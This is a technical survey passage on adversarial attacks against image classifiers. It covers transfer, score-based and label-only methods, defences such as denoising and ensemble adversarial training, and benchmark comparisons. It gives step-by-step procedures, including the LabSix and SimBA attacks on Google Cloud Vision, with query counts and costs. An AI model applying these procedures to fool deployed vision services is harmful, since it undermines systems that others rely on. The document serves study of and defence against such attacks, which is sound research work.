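A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. The worst-case column shows how each winner did against its most difficult single opponent.

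| Track | Winner's score | Organisers' best baseline | Winner's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 78.2% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Targeted attack | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Defence | 95.3% | 77.3% | 11.8% |

TSAIL's defence removed the perturbation before classifying the image. The team trained a denoising network on 20,000 ImageNet photographs that they had altered with several attacks. During training, they compared a classifier's upper-layer outputs for the cleaned image and the original, rather than comparing the two images pixel by pixel. Small errors left in the pixels can grow as they pass through a classifier, and this training penalised the errors that affected its upper layers.

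The 95.3% is an average that includes many weak attacks. Against the most effective attack, the same defence classified only 11.8% of the images correctly. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from a defence that ranked 24th. An attacker who can't test anything on the target can expect only something like the average result, but a defender may still face a stronger attack.

### How momentum helps

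TSAIL's attack began with the question of why the basic iterative method's examples transfer less well than the one-step sign method's, even though the iterative method is much stronger on the model it attacks. Kurakin and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Here, the image fits quirks of the surrogate. The iterative method recomputes the gradient at every step, so it follows small bends in the surrogate's loss that another network's loss may not share.

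The team's answer was to add momentum, a common technique for training networks. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and moves in the direction of that total:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁) )

The total starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Setting μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method, while μ = 1, which the team used, gives every past gradient equal weight. Each gradient is divided by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so that an unusually large gradient doesn't dominate the total. The attack takes T steps of size α = ε/T, so no pixel can change by more than the budget ε. The team used ten steps.

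Suppose that over four steps the scaled gradient at one pixel is +3, −1, +3 and −1. The basic method uses only the sign of each gradient, so it alternately brightens and darkens the pixel, which ends where it began. The momentum method uses the sign of the running total, which is +3, +2, +5 and +4, so it brightens the pixel every time. The alternating part of the gradient depends on the image's exact position on the surrogate's loss surface, while the part that persists describes a broader slope that other networks are more likely to share.

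*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the team's paper, reports that momentum more than doubled the basic method's success on unseen models in most cases. Success on the surrogate stayed near 100%.

For the untargeted track, the team attacked eight networks at once. They averaged the surrogates' logits, whereas Liu and colleagues had averaged the probabilities. The difference matters when one surrogate is much harder to fool than the rest. With two classes, a small change in the logits changes a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a surrogate that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.001 for one that gives it 0.001. The surrogate that is hardest to fool therefore has almost no influence on the gradient if the attacker averages probabilities, but keeps its full weight if the attacker averages logits.

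In the targeted track, by contrast, TSAIL found that their examples did not transfer at all, so they attacked several widely used networks directly. Whenever a defender had built on one of those networks, the attack was close to white-box. The winning score of 40.2% therefore probably came more from guessing which networks defenders would use than from transfer.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' success with targeted examples. Different limits on perturbation size may explain part of the conflict. A maximum change of 16 levels keeps the root mean square at or below 16, while the perturbations in Liu and colleagues' single-network tests averaged about 23.

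### Resizing, shifting and scaling the image

Another way to avoid overfitting is to compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. A perturbation that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place is unlikely to transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe three early methods that researchers usually combine with momentum:

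- The diverse inputs method resizes the image at random before each gradient calculation and pads it to a fixed size.
- The translation-invariant method looks for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image.
- The scale-invariant method averages the gradient over copies whose pixel values it has multiplied by different factors.

The team that came second in the contest's defence track used randomisation to protect a classifier. All five members later worked on the diverse inputs method, which uses random resizing to attack classifiers.

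Computing a separate gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. But image networks respond in roughly the same way when an object moves a few pixels, so the gradient for a shifted image is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging over many shifts then amounts to blurring the original gradient, so the attacker can compute one gradient, blur it and take the step.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), co-written by several members of TSAIL, tested the shortcut on eight defences. The attack combined blurring, random resizing, momentum and four ordinary surrogates. Its examples, made without any knowledge of the defences, fooled them 82% of the time on average.

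### Two defences against transfer

Adversarial training on one-step examples can leave a model vulnerable to examples transferred from other models. The training examples come from the model's own gradient, so the model can reduce its training loss either by becoming more robust or by distorting its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this distortion happens. The trained model then produces weak examples and does well on them, but examples from an undefended model still fool it. A one-step attack that begins with a small random move also fools it, because the move takes the image out of the distorted area.

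Their remedy was to take some of the training examples from other models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the procedure. To protect a model F, the defender trains three other models, makes a one-step adversarial example on each of them for every training image, and trains F on these examples with the correct label. F can't weaken the examples by distorting its own gradient, because they don't depend on that gradient.

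A model trained this way won the first round of the contest's defence track, but in the final round the organisers' ready-made version ranked 56th. It classified 77.3% of the altered images correctly on average, and 1.9% in its worst case. Once a defended model's weights are public, attackers can add it to their surrogates. TSAIL's eight surrogates included three networks trained this way, one of which had the same architecture as the organisers' version.

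Attacks without such surrogates also improved. With one ordinary surrogate, momentum alone fooled one of these defended networks less than 16% of the time. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), momentum combined with input transformations and four ordinary surrogates fooled the same network 86.6% of the time, and two similar networks about 90% of the time.

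Hosseini and colleagues (2017) proposed a different defence, NULL labelling, which lets the classifier reject an image. It adds an extra class, NULL, and has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual.
2. Make adversarial examples with different numbers of altered pixels, and work out how much probability each should give to NULL. The more pixels have changed, the higher the figure, up to 1.
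3. Continue training on both the clean images and the altered ones, using these probabilities as labels.

A digit with a few altered pixels should still get its proper label, while a heavily altered one should be labelled NULL. In their 2018 survey, Chakraborty and colleagues called this the most effective defence to date, because it rejects adversarial examples without losing accuracy on clean images. They gave no measurements to support the ranking, and their example was an MNIST digit.

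Kurakin and colleagues point out that defences based on detection work only while the attacker is unaware of the detector or the attack is weak. An attacker who knows about NULL labelling could train a surrogate with its own NULL class, then look for images that the surrogate accepts but misclassifies. Neither of the two large comparisons of attacks and defences described below includes NULL labelling, so neither supports the survey's verdict.

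### Modern attacks on strongly trained models

By the early 2020s, researchers were reporting transfer rates above 90%, mostly on undefended models or old defences, and with a budget of 16 levels. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, nine using transfer alone and four using queries. Their conditions were stricter, with a budget of 4 levels and defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under strong white-box attacks.

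One of the best transfer attacks, LGV, trains its surrogate further to produce a collection of slightly different models and attacks these in turn. It changed the answer of an undefended ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, it succeeded on 2.9%, compared with 2.8% for shifting, 2.2% for random resizing and 1.7% for the momentum method. Against Swin-L, a large transformer near the top of the ranking, none of the nine exceeded about 1.2%. The Square Attack, which uses queries, did best against both the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (16.1%) and Swin-L (8.7%).

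More computation barely helped. In one test, taking five times as many steps raised the momentum method's success rate against the defended model from 10.5% to 12.7%. That test evidently allowed larger perturbations, because the success rates started higher.

A defence that ranks highly against white-box attacks can still be weak against transfer attacks. The second-ranked model in the test combined a robust network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks worked better against it than against models with much simpler adversarial training, probably because the attackers' surrogates resembled its ordinary network.

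Djilani and colleagues then gave the attackers an adversarially trained surrogate. This raised success against robust targets by about 6.4 percentage points on average. The success rate of one attack, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against Swin-L. But against an undefended ResNet-50, these surrogates lowered success by 35 points on average, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained must guess which kind of surrogate to use.

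Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. They chose eight surrogates and sixteen targets from a pool of 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked 2,000 photographs with a budget of 16 levels. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered photographs, so a lower figure means better transfer.

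| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues conclude that making one model more robust can put others at risk, because it gives attackers a better surrogate.

Only comparisons down a column are fair, because the targets are the same. Comparisons across a row are skewed because the adversarially trained models were less accurate to begin with. All 36 of them classified between 50% and 72% of unaltered photographs correctly. Awad and colleagues nevertheless treat the drop from 32.9% to 13.2% as a measure of how much stronger the attack had become.

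The two teams probably disagree because their "robust" surrogates were different. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2 levels, then attacked with changes of 16. Djilani and colleagues took theirs from a ranking of the most robust models available, and note that earlier work found benefits from mildly robust surrogates. A little adversarial training may help a surrogate's examples fool a wider range of models, while a lot may make them effective mainly against other robust models. Neither team tested this by varying the strength of training.

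### A hundred attacks under the same conditions

A February 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues is the largest comparison of transfer attacks so far. They reviewed more than 100 methods and sorted them into six classes. Five are defined by what the attacker changes (the gradient calculation, the input, the loss function, the surrogate itself or the number of surrogates), and in the sixth the attacker trains a generator to produce perturbations. They tested the methods on the same 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16 levels and usually ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets were ordinary convolutional networks, transformers and five defences.

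The averages Wang and colleagues report include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The last column below gives the mean for the other twelve models. VMI averages gradients from points around the image, and MEF looks for places where the loss is both high and flat. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations, and DRA retrains the surrogate before attacking it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT, a transformer | Adversarially trained model | Mean of 12 unseen models |
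|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign method | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| Momentum with shifting | 57.9% | 15.3% | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| Momentum with scaling | 70.2% | 24.5% | 40.8% | 43.5% |
| Momentum with resizing | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 75.7% |
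| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 85.8% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

The earlier results still hold. Iteration makes transfer worse, but momentum more than makes up for it. Resizing and scaling add about ten more points. Shifting helps against some defences but hurts against transformers, so it looks useless on average. It raised success from 13.3% to 32.3% against one defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

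Many later methods do not improve on earlier ones. Of the 21 gradient methods listed after VMI in the benchmark, ten score lower than VMI, and three of those also score lower than plain momentum. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some researchers left out strong earlier methods of the same type. Others compared a new input transformation only with gradient methods, which tend to be weaker.

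They also found problems in how researchers run the tests:

- Some use old downloadable weights for ResNet, although newer versions are more robust.
- Some test images with fractional pixel values, which would not survive saving as an ordinary image file.
- Many new attacks compute several gradients per step, so they use far more computation than the methods they beat.

Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, but their own tables contain only success rates. It is therefore unclear how much of OPS's lead comes from extra computation.

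Using several surrogates still helps. The simple ensemble attack succeeded against a Swin transformer 65.3% of the time with four convolutional networks, up from 28.1% with one. Wang and colleagues write that adjusting the surrogates' weights works better than weighting them equally, but their figures don't support this. Of the four methods they cite, three have a lower average than the simple ensemble's 66.8%, and the fourth reaches 67.1%.

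The denoiser that won the 2017 defence track is also in the benchmark. Momentum alone fools it 17.9% of the time, and OPS 98.1%.

Adversarial training has held up better, and the 40% in the table makes it look weaker than it is. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success for the attack, even if the model would have given it for the unaltered photograph. Adversarially trained models make many such mistakes, and even the weakest attack in the benchmark scores 38.4% against this one. The first seven attacks in the table therefore added little to its ordinary errors. Djilani and colleagues counted only changed answers and used a quarter of the budget, so their figures are much lower.

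Transfer is also still much harder when the attacker may alter only some of the pixels. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacks that change about a tenth of the pixels by at most 10 levels. Their method adjusts the penalty on altered pixels throughout training. It succeeded 42.1% of the time on convolutional networks, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier attack, but only 13.5% of the time on transformers, compared with 9.1%.

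For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps instead of ten. The simple ensemble attack, based on Liu and colleagues' idea, produced the chosen class less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers. The best method overall, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, succeeded between 41.5% and 93.6% of the time on the transformers, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. OPS was the exception, reaching 45.2% on that model, but it did much worse than the best method on undefended networks.

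## Attacking with scores: Google Cloud Vision

An attacker who sends no queries depends on a surrogate resembling the target, and targeted attacks made this way usually fail. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that only 18% of the targeted examples that Liu's team made with several networks at once carried over to Clarifai. But many services return a confidence score with each label. If the score for "cat" drops from 0.91 to 0.90 after a small change to a photograph, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the label is still "cat". Score-based attacks rely on such comparisons, and most of them need no surrogate.

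### One pixel at a time

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) began by changing one or a few random pixels and checking the network's output. They then chose the pixels by greedy local search, keeping whichever change lowered the correct class's score most. Such a search can get stuck because it never accepts a change that raises the score now but would lead to a lower one later.

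Ilyas and colleagues report that the most successful version on CIFAR-10 fooled the network 70% of the time and took 17,000 queries on average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the attack used more than five queries per value.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the scores to estimate the gradient and then ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack with the estimate. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. To find how fast the loss f changes with the i-th value of the image, the attacker raises that value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares:

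ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, and h is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.0003 with the value raised and 2.0001 with it lowered, the slope is 0.0002 / 0.0002 = 1.

Carlini and Wagner's loss compares logits, which a black-box attacker can't see. Chen and colleagues replaced them with the logarithms of the probabilities. This loses nothing, because the softmax divides every class by the same total, and the total cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another:

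log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ = Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ

The difficulty is the number of queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. At two queries per value, one full estimate takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates only those values, and repeats. On large images, it first searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the photograph. For difficult images, it moves on to 64 × 64 and 128 × 128, and concentrates on regions where the perturbation has already changed most.

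On MNIST, ZOO's targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time, with perturbations about as small as those of the white-box attack. Examples made with the same loss on a trained surrogate succeeded 26.7% of the time. On ImageNet, ZOO's untargeted attacks fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs, using up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per photograph.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet took far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel that had already resisted an untargeted attack and aimed for "grand piano", which the network initially gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. By the end, "grand piano" ranked first with a probability of just over 0.6%, so the network gave no class a high probability.

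They ran the networks on their own computers, where a query takes time but costs no money. On a commercial service, h would also be too small. A change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round it away.

### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues belonged to LabSix, a research group run by MIT students. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI*, Ilyas calls changing single pixels "inefficient and impractical" for large images. Their method instead changes all the pixels at once.

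The attacker draws a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers, one for each value in the image. Two queries then give the slope of the score F along u:

( F(x + σu) − F(x − σu) ) / 2σ ≈ ∇F · u

This number mixes the effects of all the pixels. To separate them, the attacker multiplies the slope by u and averages the results over many directions. Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 4, which contributes (4, 4). Along (1, −1) the slope is 2, which contributes (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), the true gradient.

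With more pixels than directions the recovery is no longer exact, but it is still correct on average. The numbers in u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the effects of other pixels cancel out over many draws. Ilyas and colleagues write the estimate as

ĝ = (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · F(x + σuᵢ)

They set n to 50 and σ to 0.001. Half of the 50 directions are the negatives of the other half, so each estimate compares 25 pairs of images. (Their pseudocode would use 50 pairs.) The method is a form of natural evolution strategies, an existing technique for optimising without derivatives.

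Twenty-five random directions give very little information about a gradient with 268,203 components. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25 / 268,203), or 0.01, so the two are almost at right angles. But the attacker can make more than 10,000 such estimates with the queries needed for one full estimate, and the small gains add up while the errors largely cancel. Ilyas and colleagues also bound the length of the estimate, but this doesn't explain the attack's success, because projected gradient descent with a maximum-norm budget uses only the signs of the estimate's components.

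They tested the attack on Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs, a random target class for each, and a maximum change of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. It succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 steps. An earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports the same success rate but a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is more than twice the median because a minority of images needed far more queries.

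In the same version, the attacker looked for perturbations to ten photographs that would still work when the image was turned by up to 30 degrees either way. The perturbations worked about 96% of the time, but finding each one took an average of 3.78 million queries.

### Turning skiers into a dog

In December 2017, LabSix announced an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels the contents of photographs. Google trained Cloud Vision on its own data, whereas customers supplied the training data for the Google service that Papernot's team had attacked with images of digits.

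The service distinguished several thousand labels, but Google published no list of them. For each photograph it returned at most ten labels with scores, and the number of labels varied. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the scores were neither probabilities nor logits. For one of their altered images, the service returned:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog like mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
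| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |
| Ice | 65% |
| Fun | 60% |
| Freezing | 60% |
| Glacial landform | 50% |

These scores add up to 634%. Ordinary class probabilities add up to 100%, because only one class can be correct. Here, a photograph can show both a dog and snow, so a high score for one label need not lower the score for another. The attacker can still use these scores, because he or she only needs to know whether the score for "dog" has gone up or down.

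The short list was a bigger obstacle. The original photograph showed skiers, and "dog" was not among its labels, so the attacker had no score for "dog" to improve. A small change to the photograph would probably not have put "dog" on the list.

LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes the solution: start with an image of the target class and gradually turn it into the other picture. The attack ran as follows:

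1. Take a photograph that the service labels "dog". Move each pixel just far enough to lie within a wide margin of the skiing photograph. In the ImageNet tests, this margin was half of the full brightness range.
2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score along random directions, and take a step that raises the score.
3. Narrow the margin slightly, which pulls the image towards the skiers, and check that "dog" is still on the list. If it isn't, try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, widen the margin again and narrow it more slowly from then on.
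4. Repeat until the margin equals the perturbation budget and "dog" is the top label.

The result looked like the skiers, but none of the nine labels the service gave it, listed in the table above, refers to skiing. The budget was 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, twice the budget in the ImageNet tests.

Ilyas and colleagues do not say how many queries this took. In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) estimate about 20,000, based on some 170 gradient estimates. They put the cost at about $26 in 2019 prices. Almost any attacker could afford that, though a service could notice 20,000 nearly identical images.

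The skiers are a single example, so they can't establish a success rate for the service. The best evidence comes from the test on Inception v3 in which the attacker saw only the top label and its score. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times as many as when the attacker saw all the scores.

LabSix also ran an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun", because the service gave several related labels, such as "weapon" and "firearm", and removing only the top one would have left the others.

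Neither result lasted. Juuti and colleagues found that by March 2019, Google had retrained the service and the skiing image no longer fooled it.

### Using what is known about gradients

An attack that uses random directions treats every pixel as unrelated to its neighbours and every step as unrelated to the last. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proved that a standard least-squares estimate is, in a certain sense, the best possible without further information, and that existing attacks already performed nearly as well. Reducing the number of queries further would require prior knowledge about gradients.

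The attack uses two regularities in the gradient. The gradient changes little between steps, so the last estimate is a good first guess for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate them a block at a time. If all the pixels in each 6 × 6 block of a 300 × 300 colour image share one value per colour channel, the number of unknowns falls from 270,000 to 7,500.

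The attack combines them through bandit optimisation, a method for making repeated choices when you see only the result of the option you chose. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with each new pair of queries. *Prior Convictions* reports a two- to six-fold improvement in success rate and query efficiency.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a much simpler method that did even better. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step along it to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting it, and if that fails too, moves on to another direction. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries.

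The directions are all at right angles to one another, so no step cancels another, and T steps of length 0.2 produce a perturbation of length 0.2 × √T. After 400 steps, the length is 4. The directions can be single pixels or smooth, wave-like patterns across the whole image. Guo and colleagues found that 98% of the smooth patterns lowered the correct class's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixels. With so many useful directions, an attacker gains little by searching for the best one.

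They compared untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Average queries | Average Euclidean size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (Ilyas and colleagues) | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, single pixels | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, smooth patterns | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The comparison is probably unfair to the random-direction attack, which was designed to limit the largest change to any pixel rather than the Euclidean size of the whole change. With its default settings, the attack also needed fewer queries for targeted attacks (20,614) than for untargeted ones, even though untargeted attacks should be easier. Those settings may not have suited the test.

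Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, trying to remove the three highest-scoring labels for each of 50 photographs. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the photographs after 5,000 queries each, which cost $7.50 per photograph. The service labelled one altered picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun".

### The Square Attack

A step that SimBA accepts early on may turn out to be a mistake, and later steps can't undo it because they all point in other directions. The Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, can overwrite its earlier changes. It makes no attempt to estimate a gradient. The attacker tracks the margin

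L = F(x′)ᵧ − largest F(x′)ₖ among classes k ≠ y

which is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. The attack succeeds when L falls below zero. The version for the maximum norm works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, decide at random whether the whole square goes up or down.
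3. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε accordingly, and query the target.
4. Keep the square if L has fallen. Otherwise, restore what was there before.
5. Stop if the target misclassifies the image. If not, go back to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so that large squares find a rough solution quickly and smaller ones refine it. With 10,000 queries available, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If the first squares cover 5% of an image 224 pixels wide, their sides start at 50 pixels and end at 3.

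The attack always changes every pixel by the maximum the budget allows, except pixels close to black or white, so the attacker has to choose only the direction of each change and not its size. Squares also suit convolutional networks, because these process an image through small filters that respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their random search converges, but one of the proof's assumptions does not hold directly for the squares, so the evidence for the attack itself is mainly experimental.

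On ImageNet, untargeted attacks needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method for the maximum norm. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, later ran the Square Attack on Inception v3 with a budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 photographs, with an average of 221 queries, while SimBA succeeded on 84.8%, with an average of 1,567. The earlier random-direction attack had needed a median of 11,550 queries on the same network with the same budget, although it was aiming for particular classes.

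The Square Attack is also useful for testing defences, because it can expose gradient masking. Suppose a defended network's scores stay constant when pixels change by less than 0.001 but shift sharply when they change by 0.03. Backpropagation finds no slope at the original image, and neither does ZOO, because its two queries lie in the flat area and return the same score. But with a budget of 0.05, the first stripes move every pixel past the flat area, and each new square can change a pixel by up to 0.1. The attack compares scores at points far apart, so it doesn't need a slope.

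If the Square Attack succeeds much more often than projected gradient descent, the gradient must be misleading. Zou and colleagues used the Square Attack to check whether their networks, which resisted gradient attacks, also resisted an attack that doesn't use gradients.

A failed Square Attack does not show that a network is robust. If a service rounds its scores so coarsely that a new square doesn't change the reported values, the attack can't tell whether the square helped, and it may fail on a network that is still easy to fool.

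### Learned search

The Square Attack keeps only its best image so far and discards the information from failed attempts. The attack by Krone and colleagues, called RIBA, stores every attempt with its score and trains two small models on them. The critic learns to predict the target's response to a perturbation, and the actor learns to generate perturbations that the critic rates highly. After each query, the attack updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times on the attacker's own computer. Both models are trained from scratch for every photograph.

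The critic is in effect a tiny surrogate, with a single hidden layer of six units, that only has to be accurate for one image. Krone and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

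RIBA's lead here may be partly due to tuning. Krone and colleagues chose its settings on this same combination of network and data, while the other attacks used their developers' recommended settings. On ImageNet, RIBA fooled a vision transformer with 22.5% fewer queries at the median, although its average query count was not quite competitive.

### Borrowing a direction from other models

An attacker can also use public networks to choose the changes and the target's scores only to check them. Juuti and colleagues did this with up to ten public ImageNet classifiers. Like the LabSix attack, theirs started from an image of the target class and moved towards the original, but it computed the gradient on the public classifiers.

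They tried it on Google Cloud Vision with the same skiing photograph, aiming for the label "Canidae", the dog family. In May 2019 it took about 500 queries per image on average, which cost roughly $0.60, compared with the estimated 20,000 queries for the original attack. In January, about 400 queries had been enough with half the perturbation budget, so the service seemed to have become harder to fool by May.

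Their results on public networks were far better. Against ResNet-152, a combination of surrogate methods reached the target class 98% of the time with an average of 28 queries, although the target returned only its top label and score. The random-direction attack succeeded less often and used more than 1,200 times as many queries. But the surrogates included networks closely related to the targets. When VGG-16 was the target, adding VGG-11, a smaller version of the same network, to the surrogates raised one attack's success rate from 54% to 85%. Google's network had different labels and private training data, which probably explains much of the gap between 28 queries and 500.

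Some recent attacks learn from surrogates in advance. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared several of these attacks and AdvFlow, with a limit of 100 queries per photograph. CGAttack learns from surrogates which perturbations are likely to work, then adjusts part of what it has learned to the target. MCGAttack trains on several surrogates so that it can adapt quickly to a new target. DifAttack learns to separate an image's visible content from the features that mislead a classifier, and searches only among those features. AdvFlow has no surrogate and uses random directions to steer a pretrained image generator.

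The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The averages cover only successful attacks. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% (18) | 5.8% (32) | 4.1% (24) |
| CGAttack | 44.0% (18) | 22.2% (16) | 19.5% (26) |
| DifAttack | 46.7% (37) | 17.2% (46) | 23.9% (46) |
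| MCGAttack | 82.6% (4) | 49.4% (30) | 23.8% (31) |

Surrogates help a great deal when queries are this scarce, but the benefit depends on the target. MCGAttack's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took about four queries, but it failed on three-quarters of the photographs when the target was Swin.

Song and colleagues propose an attack that needs no surrogate and doesn't limit how much the pixels can change. A language model suggests edits to the photograph's background, its weather, or the colour and material of its surfaces. An image generator makes the edits, and the target scores the results. The attack tells the language model which edit worked best, then runs another greedy local search, this time over written instructions instead of pixels, adding one edit at a time and keeping each combination that brings the target closer to a mistake.

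The attack had the highest success rate on all eight networks tested, with at most 100 queries per photograph. The edits change far more of the picture than any perturbation budget in the earlier tests allowed, so the success rates are not directly comparable. The same language model also checked whether each edited picture looked natural and still showed the original subject. If it approved pictures it should have rejected, some of the answers counted as the target's mistakes may have been reasonable for the edited pictures.

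## Attacking with labels alone: the Boundary Attack and its successors

A service can block score-based attacks by returning only the name of the class. The attacker then gets the same label back for nearly every small change to an ordinary photograph. Small changes alter the label only near the decision boundary, where two classes meet, so label-only attackers search mostly near it.

### The Boundary Attack

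In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs neither scores nor a surrogate. The attacker starts with an image that the target already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original, and gradually brings it closer:

1. Choose a starting image. For an untargeted attack, random noise will do, provided the target doesn't give it the original's label. For a targeted attack, use any photograph that the target assigns to the chosen class.
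2. Take a small step in a random direction, adjusted so that the image stays as far from the original as before. This moves the image sideways, roughly along the boundary.
3. Take a smaller step straight towards the original.
4. Query the target. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the image starts 10 units from the original, and each inward step covers 1% of the remaining distance. After 100 successful steps, the distance is 3.7. Without the sideways steps, the attacker would soon reach the boundary and get stuck, even if another part of the boundary were much closer to the original.

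The attacker adjusts the step sizes during the search. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half the random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for how sharply the boundary curves, and the attacker shortens them. Near the closest point, almost any inward step crosses the boundary, so the inward steps shrink towards zero and the search ends.

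Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with white-box methods on ResNet-50, including DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the input to the nearest boundary. A forward pass, like a query, computes the network's answer, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack | Median squared change per pixel value | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
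| DeepFool | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 37 |
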